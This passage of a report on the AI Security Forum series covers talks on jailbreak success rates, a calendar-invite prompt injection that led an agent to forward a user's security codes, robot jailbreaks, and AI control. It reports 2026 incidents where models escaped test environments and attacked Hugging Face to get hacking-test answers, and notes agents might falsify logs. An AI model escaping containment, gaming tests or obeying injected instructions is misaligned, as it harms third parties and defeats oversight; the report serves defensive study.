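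Evan Miyazono of the nonprofit Atlas Computing wanted to prevent the flaws instead, with the kind of mathematical proof that Dalrymple proposed for chip software. According to FAR.AI's summary of Miyazono (2025), *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, too few specialists can write such proofs, but AI could soon make up for the shortage.

### Davies's plan for safeguards

Xander Davies led AISI's safeguards team, which tries to get past the measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a deployed model. In 2024 this was easy. When a model refused a dangerous question, the team rephrased it and the model answered. Such workarounds are called jailbreaks, and Davies's charts for that year showed their success rate reaching 100 per cent. Little harm followed, because the answers were not very useful. In *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025) expected more capable models, more sophisticated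 attackers and much stronger defences.

One of Davies's two main aims was to make closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, harder to misuse. Davies argued that safeguards on the best closed models are useful even though criminals can download open models, because they preserve a gap between defensive and malicious use and give society time to prepare. Davies also said that developers should give defenders new capabilities early and, since jailbreaks would probably never disappear, learn to spot new ones quickly and retrain their models against them.

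The other aim was to protect well-meaning users from outsiders. An AI agent that checks someone's calendar may come across an invitation containing an attacker's instructions and follow them. In one test Davies showed, the agent searched for the user's Facebook security codes and forwarded them. Davies said this field was at a much earlier stage and needed good tests before anything else.

Defences against jailbreaks have improved since then, but attackers still get through. Davies pointed to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system that stopped most attackers in trials but was not yet in use. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method for producing jailbreaks that work across many questions, even on the best-defended systems. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported before releasing GPT-6 Astra that the model declined 91.5 per cent of cyber-related jailbreak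 attempts, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded, and an attacker can try more than once. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had until recently doubted that defences against determined misuse could work at all, according to the podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

Some defenders now have early access. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted security teams a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many of these teams had complained that ordinary models refused too much of their legitimate work, a problem Davies had warned about.

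In July 2026, AISI found that on cyber tasks, the leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On this evidence, a safeguard on a closed model gives society about half a year before an open model can do the same tasks. Davies had called open models much harder to protect, but ran out of time before reaching them in the talk.

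Melissa Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models* (2025) that models trained on biological data need different tests. She explained that testers may create dangerous new knowledge, and that confirming a result can require laboratory work with its own risk of accidents.

### Robots and military systems

Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University described experiments in jailbreaking self-driving cars, unmanned ground vehicles and robot dogs. According to FAR.AI's recap, his team made such systems take unsafe actions, including blocking emergency exits and spying on people. The recap doesn't give success rates.

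Gregory Allen, then at the Washington think tank CSIS, discussed competition with China and military AI's move from recognising images and speech towards autonomous weapons. FAR.AI has published a summary of *Fireside Chat with Gregory Allen* (2025) but no transcript. Reiner devoted the second half of his talk to the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, advise leaders and pass on their orders. The United States was modernising these systems and planned to use AI in them. Reiner warned that the new weaknesses and uncertainty could make nuclear war more likely.

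Austin Carson, founder of the Washington nonprofit SeedAI, spent three years pushing for an amendment to the annual US defence bill. The amendment asked the Pentagon to study the risks of several language models interacting in military decision systems. It passed, but Carson (2025) said in *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government* that he later learned the defence research agency DARPA had already begun such a programme. He believed the years of lobbying were largely responsible for the programme.

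### Kolter and Shlegeris on autonomy and open models

Zico Kolter headed Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, sat on OpenAI's board and had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, moderated the session and often disagreed.

Kolter and Shlegeris differed first over how much freedom companies would give their systems. Kolter (2025), in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, said that very few laboratories were trying to build fully autonomous AI, because developers want guard rails around what an agent can do. Shlegeris had built an agent that needed a human to press Enter before it ran each command. He thought the obvious next step was to remove the key press, because anyone who wants a lot of work from an AI will find it tedious to check everything. Kolter replied that an agent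 without the key press was still far from fully autonomous, as long as the machine it ran on didn't hold the agent's own weights and code. As far as he knew, no OpenAI system had access to its own weights and code.

Kolter expected three kinds of trouble, in this order: outsiders manipulating people's AI agents, users deliberately doing harm with AI, and AI systems escaping human control. Kolter said researchers should work on all three at once, but admitted having long regarded loss of control as hypothetical. Nobody could yet measure how much any research reduced that risk, Kolter said. For the near future, Kolter worried more about powerful models in wide circulation than about those that companies ran internally.

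In the sharpest exchange, Shlegeris and Kolter discussed whether security would improve quickly enough. Shlegeris had heard security experts say that SL5 would take five years, while friends at OpenAI talked of superintelligence in about three. Shlegeris concluded that the industry was clearly not on track, and found it hard to put the chance of wildly inadequate security below 50 per cent. Kolter thought that SL3 might be acceptable for AI able to replace some human labour, since its theft would mainly hurt a company's competitive position. Kolter also thought that adequate security was possible within three years but would take a great deal of work.

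Kolter said that even SL5 wouldn't prevent distillation. A competitor could copy a model that way, or catch up without copying, and publish the weights perhaps a year later. Kolter hoped that companies would refuse to publish a model capable of taking over the world, but had more faith in individuals than in how people and companies behave together. AISI's later measurements support the worry about open models catching up, but don't show how much of this was due to copying.

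### Agents that left their test environments

Seventeen months after this conversation, models under internal testing attacked another company. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected and repelled an attack by an autonomous AI system. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had carried out the attack. According to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), the models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a hacking test. Anthropic, Meta and AISI reported similar incidents.

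In AISI's case, agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software or services it relies on. In simulations, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI, however, said that Astra was far less inclined than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions. Both findings may be correct, since a model can improve on one measure and get worse on another.

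The organisers of the 2024 Las Vegas forum had listed a related danger, models copying their own weights out of a developer's systems. In the Hugging Face case, the models were trying to get test answers, so Kolter's precaution of keeping an agent away from its own weights would not have prevented the attack. Shlegeris's Paris talk, *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, offered a more useful view, that an AI agent inside a company can itself be an insider threat.

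## How did the series develop after Paris, and what can be traced to it?

Three more forums followed in 2025, and the organisers announced another for June 2026. They again scheduled the Las Vegas forum alongside DEF CON, while the Tel Aviv forum fell within CyberWeek, an Israeli security conference. Washington was a new location for the series.

| Date | Place | Size | Organisers | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
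| 9 July 2025 | National Press Club, Washington | About 150 | Hamza Chaudry, Grace Werner, Caleb Parikh | Policy; cooperation between government and companies |
| 7 August 2025 | Palms Casino Resort, Las Vegas | About 200 planned | Harrison Gietz, Nandini Shiralkar, Caleb Parikh, Eli Parkes | Technical talks and hands-on workshops |
| 10 December 2025 | Tel Aviv University | About 200 planned | Ezra Hausdorff, Shanni Gurkevitch, Eli Parkes, Caleb Parikh | Much the same themes as Las Vegas, with more academics and investors |
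| 18 June 2026 (announced) | Conrad hotel, Washington | Not announced | Hamza Chaudry, Grace Werner, Caleb Parikh | Hardware, weights, sharing of intelligence, partnerships |

There is no known public account of the June 2026 forum, or evidence of a Las Vegas edition that August. Either may still have happened, since the organisers publish little afterwards. An unsigned application page calls the June event the "3rd Annual", but the AI Security Forum describes it as the second in Washington, which matches the known editions.

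### Changes in the programme

Model weights have been a theme of every edition, at first under the broader heading of intellectual property. Tests of how well models can hack were also a theme of every edition until the end of 2025. The other themes changed a good deal. For Las Vegas in 2025, the organisers dropped two of the previous year's six themes (cyber capability policy and self-exfiltration) and added four: hardware-enabled verification, supply chain security, AI as an insider risk, and adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs designed to make a model fail).

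The insider theme is wider than the one it replaced, because a model that copies its own weights is only one kind of disloyal insider. An agent might instead sabotage research or plant flaws in code. Buck Shlegeris had two sessions on the subject. According to the description of the second, agents doing AI research get access to secret methods, weights and huge amounts of computing power, which developers are very wary of giving to unvetted human employees.

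Hardware verification means checking what a group of AI chips has been used for. Mauricio Baker of RAND argued for it as a way to prevent theft, detect models running without permission, and verify international agreements. Twig Theis's supply chain talk covered how hardware can be compromised at any point from design to disposal.

The cyber tests had also moved on from capture-the-flag puzzles. Presenters at one session described collecting real web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. One AI agent set up the applications and planted flags in them, and a second attacked them and looked for unknown flaws. Unknown flaws have no published solutions, so this method avoids one of Ghanem's complaints about the puzzles.

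The Washington programme centred on policymakers. The listed speakers and workshop leads included two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Don Beyer, along with congressional staff and Nvidia's chief security officer. One of the three workshops was about public-private partnerships, and the themes included information sharing and policy frameworks. For 2026 the organisers replaced the evaluation of cyber capabilities with "strengthening cyber capabilities", which suggests that they had begun to present AI hacking skill as something to build as well as measure.

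Neither Washington list mentions AI systems as a threat to their own developers. The organisers may have chosen themes that their guests would accept. Abbey Chaver, who works for the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and was on the Tel Aviv speakers' list, writes in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that protecting systems from rogue AI is somewhat outside the range of ideas that policymakers take seriously.

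### Three talks from Las Vegas in 2025

Jason Clinton's keynote was "The Path to ASL-3 at Anthropic". ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is a tier in Anthropic's if-then commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was applying the tier's protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The tier's deployment standard is meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its security standard is meant to make it hard for attackers without government backing, such as criminal groups, to steal the model's weights. The security standard includes limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, an idea close to RAND's monthly allowance for researchers. It did not cover the most capable state attackers, who worried Nevo and Lahav most, so a company could meet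 the standard and still be vulnerable to them.

The published abstract describes only a look back at how Anthropic reached the level and what was difficult about it. The difficulties would be the most useful part for both other companies and thieves.

Joshua Saxe, who led AI security at Meta, talked about agents that make sensitive decisions while reading material an attacker may have written, as in the calendar attack that Davies demonstrated in Paris. According to the abstract, Saxe argued that this problem, like others in security, has no universal solution that removes all risk. The security industry spent years looking for complete answers to malware, insecure software and ransomware, but a changing mixture of partial measures brought the risk down to an "acceptable, though not perfect, steady state".

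The comparison is convincing for losses that a company can absorb or undo, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank can refund or files that a hospital can restore from a backup. The comparison is weaker for stolen weights, which nobody can recall, so the acceptable failure rate would have to be much lower for an agent with access to weights than for one that manages a calendar.

Yogev Bar-On, co-founder of Attestable, proposed protecting weights with zero-knowledge proofs. These let someone prove that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret data they used. According to the abstract, the method could help prevent both theft and sabotage of weights. The abstract doesn't explain how, but one possible design would attach to everything leaving the server a proof that it is the approved model's answer to a real question. A device at the exit would check the proofs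 and block anything without a valid one, including a piece of the weights disguised as an answer.

This would require less trust in the chip's manufacturer than the attestation Bursell described, because the check relies on mathematics instead of a key built into the processor. The usual objection is that producing a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation. According to Bar-On's abstract, AI workloads suit the method unusually well. The method would not address distillation, even if proofs took little computing to produce.

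### Who runs the forum and who pays

Parikh is the only person listed on the organisers' pages for every edition since 2024. The forum's fiscal sponsor is Hack Club, a nonprofit best known for supporting teenage programmers, so the forum can accept donations through Hack Club's charitable status. The Washington 2025 event was instead a project of another nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund co-ran the 2025 Las Vegas event with ERA, a research fellowship, and the Tel Aviv event with the Heron AI Security Initiative, which advises people on AI security careers.

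Public donations have contributed almost nothing. In February 2026, the AI Security Forum's donation page showed $32.26 raised towards a goal of $100,000. On a later version of the page, the Forum says that $10 a month roughly covers the ticket of someone who attends one event a year, and says the same of $50 a month. By either estimate, the amount raised by February was less than the cost of one ticket.

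The money must therefore come mostly from elsewhere. The event pages list some sponsors but no amounts. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, co-sponsored the dinner in Las Vegas. The investment firm Halcyon Ventures did the same in Tel Aviv, where one of its investors was a listed speaker. Chaver wrote that Coefficient Giving was interested in funding in-person forums for collaboration, but that isn't evidence that it gave this one a grant.

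The AI Security Forum lists nine advisors, eight of whom also spoke at Las Vegas in 2025. They include Clinton, Nevo, Lahav, Jacob Lagerros, who helped to organise the first two forums under the present name, and Wim van der Schoot, who ran the 2023 event and had since joined Anthropic's security team. Several advisors work for companies that sell security products or services. The field is small and has few experts to choose from, but the overlap lets much the same people influence the forum and speak at it.

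### The report on AI agents

The forum has published little under its own name. Reletter's *AI Security Forum Substack* page shows four issues of the forum's newsletter, one of which is a list of high-impact projects by Lukas Berglund and Parikh. Any larger influence would have to show up in other people's work.

The forum's best-documented influence is on *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, a June 2025 report on the security of AI agents. In it, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) wrote up a workshop convened by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research; RAND; and the security company Palo Alto Networks. They thank participants of the Paris forum in the acknowledgements for early feedback "that shaped the workshop", but do not state how much it changed. All three returned to discuss the finished report on stage in Las Vegas that August.

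It starts from the premise that agents undermine several assumptions behind ordinary security. Many systems rely on a person to make the critical decisions or notice something odd, but an autonomous agent may act without one. Investigators rely on logs, but an agent may write logs that don't match what it did, or alter them before anyone checks. Defenders also judge which attacks are likely partly by what human attackers will tolerate. An agent has no working hours and doesn't get bored, so slow, very careful attacks may become practical.

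Nichols and colleagues sort the work into three parts: protecting agents from attack, protecting the data and goals that users entrust to them, and protecting everyone else from agents built to do harm. To protect agents, they suggest a bill of materials for each one, listing its components and where they came from, so that a flaw in one component can be traced to every agent that contains it. To protect everyone else, they suggest honeypots, which are fake databases or websites that expose malicious agents that interact with them. The workshop's participants did not rank the proposals, but they repeatedly asked for a realistic, shared test environment, because without one nobody can compare defences directly.

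### Did North Star produce anything?

Nevo and Lahav promised a ranking when they announced North Star in Paris. In Pattern Labs' transcript, Lahav says he hopes to show something much more complete by the next forum, which was held in Washington five months later. He also mentions an earlier workshop, probably the one he and Nevo were scheduled to lead at the AI Security Forum in 2024.

No publication called North Star has been found, but a paper published in July 2026 closely fits the description. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) is based on interviews with senior experts, followed by a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects. Seven more experts judged how hard each project would be to carry out. Lahav and Nevo are both authors, and their organisations, Irregular and RAND, produced the paper together.

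The paper by Gekker and colleagues, published seventeen months after North Star was announced, is probably what the project became. This is an inference, because they mention neither the project nor the forum in their acknowledgements or their summary of the method. The two early priorities from the Paris talk, security costs and hacking limits, do not appear under their own names in the final rankings, so the expert process either changed the agenda or merged them into broader items.

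The paper lists the top ten areas by importance and the top ten by cost-effectiveness, which here means importance relative to the effort needed and to how much others are already doing. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranks first for importance, and a public collection of trusted tools and guidance ranks first for cost-effectiveness. Only two areas are on both lists: sharing information about threats and incidents, and managing the risks of AI agents. Confidential computing and a tamper-proof device for holding weights, both also in the RAND report, rank fourth and eighth for importance but are not on the cost-effectiveness list. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important areas are also among the hardest to carry out.

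Scores from so few people are better read as informed opinion than as measurement. The paper also discloses a commercial interest. Irregular sells testing and auditing to AI companies, its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the paper recommends more testing and auditing. RAND had independent reviewers check for this kind of bias.

### Shared names in a small field

At least seven of the paper's twelve authors have advised the forum or been on one of its speakers' lists. This is weak evidence of influence, because the field is so small that almost any serious paper on the subject would share authors with the forum's programme, whether or not the forum had contributed anything. Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against existential risk, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. The estimate covers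 a narrower area than the forum does, and Chaver called the investigation behind it relatively shallow, but an event for 200 people could hold all 120.

Similar ideas are weak evidence for the same reason. The Washington event's themes in 2025 included information sharing and public-private coordination, and a year later *AI Security Priorities* ranked both among the ten most important areas. But Ladish had argued for cooperation between companies and government in February 2024, before the first forum under the present name. RAND's report on model weights plainly influenced the forum, rather than the reverse. Chaver credits the report with shaping the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it came out before the August 2024 forum.

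The forum's most likely contribution is introducing people who go on to work together, which leaves few documents. Chaver thought the field still lacked industry gatherings, and this supports the case for holding them. Figures on how many participants changed jobs or began projects because of a forum would test whether it has had this effect, but the organisers have not published any.

### Recorded and closed sessions

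The AI Security Forum's confidentiality rules make its influence harder to trace. Under its 2024 policy, anyone who breaks them may be excluded from future events. For Las Vegas in 2025, the organisers let speakers set their own terms. The forum's *Vegas Forum Schedule* lists 23 talks and workshops between the opening remarks and the closing panel, and marks five as not to be recorded, not to be shared, or both. Clinton's was one of the five, and the only one under the Chatham House Rule.

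There are good reasons not to record some sessions. A security chief who explains in public which defences were hardest to build tells attackers where to look, and few employers would allow it. Without a closed room, the speaker would probably leave out the useful parts. *AI Security Priorities* describes attackers who share tools and methods while defenders often work alone, and its experts ranked trusted channels for sharing such information second in importance. Even public facts can become sensitive when combined. Lagerros used satellite pictures, amateur drone footage and utility diagrams to show how an attacker might approach one of the world's largest AI data centres, and that session was also marked not to be recorded.

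Companies decide largely for themselves whether they have met their own security commitments, and a closed talk to colleagues gives the public no way to check. Errors also last longer when fewer people can hear them. The Paris forum was recorded, so anyone can check Lahav's figure for Chinese state attackers against the one in the RAND report. Outside checking is more valuable because the forum's advisors, its speakers and the companies that sell security overlap.

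Letting each speaker decide is a reasonable compromise for technical details, which outsiders seldom need, but it works less well for claims about how secure a company is. A company could keep the details of its defences private and still publish which class of attacker it believes it can stop, who tested this, and what they found.
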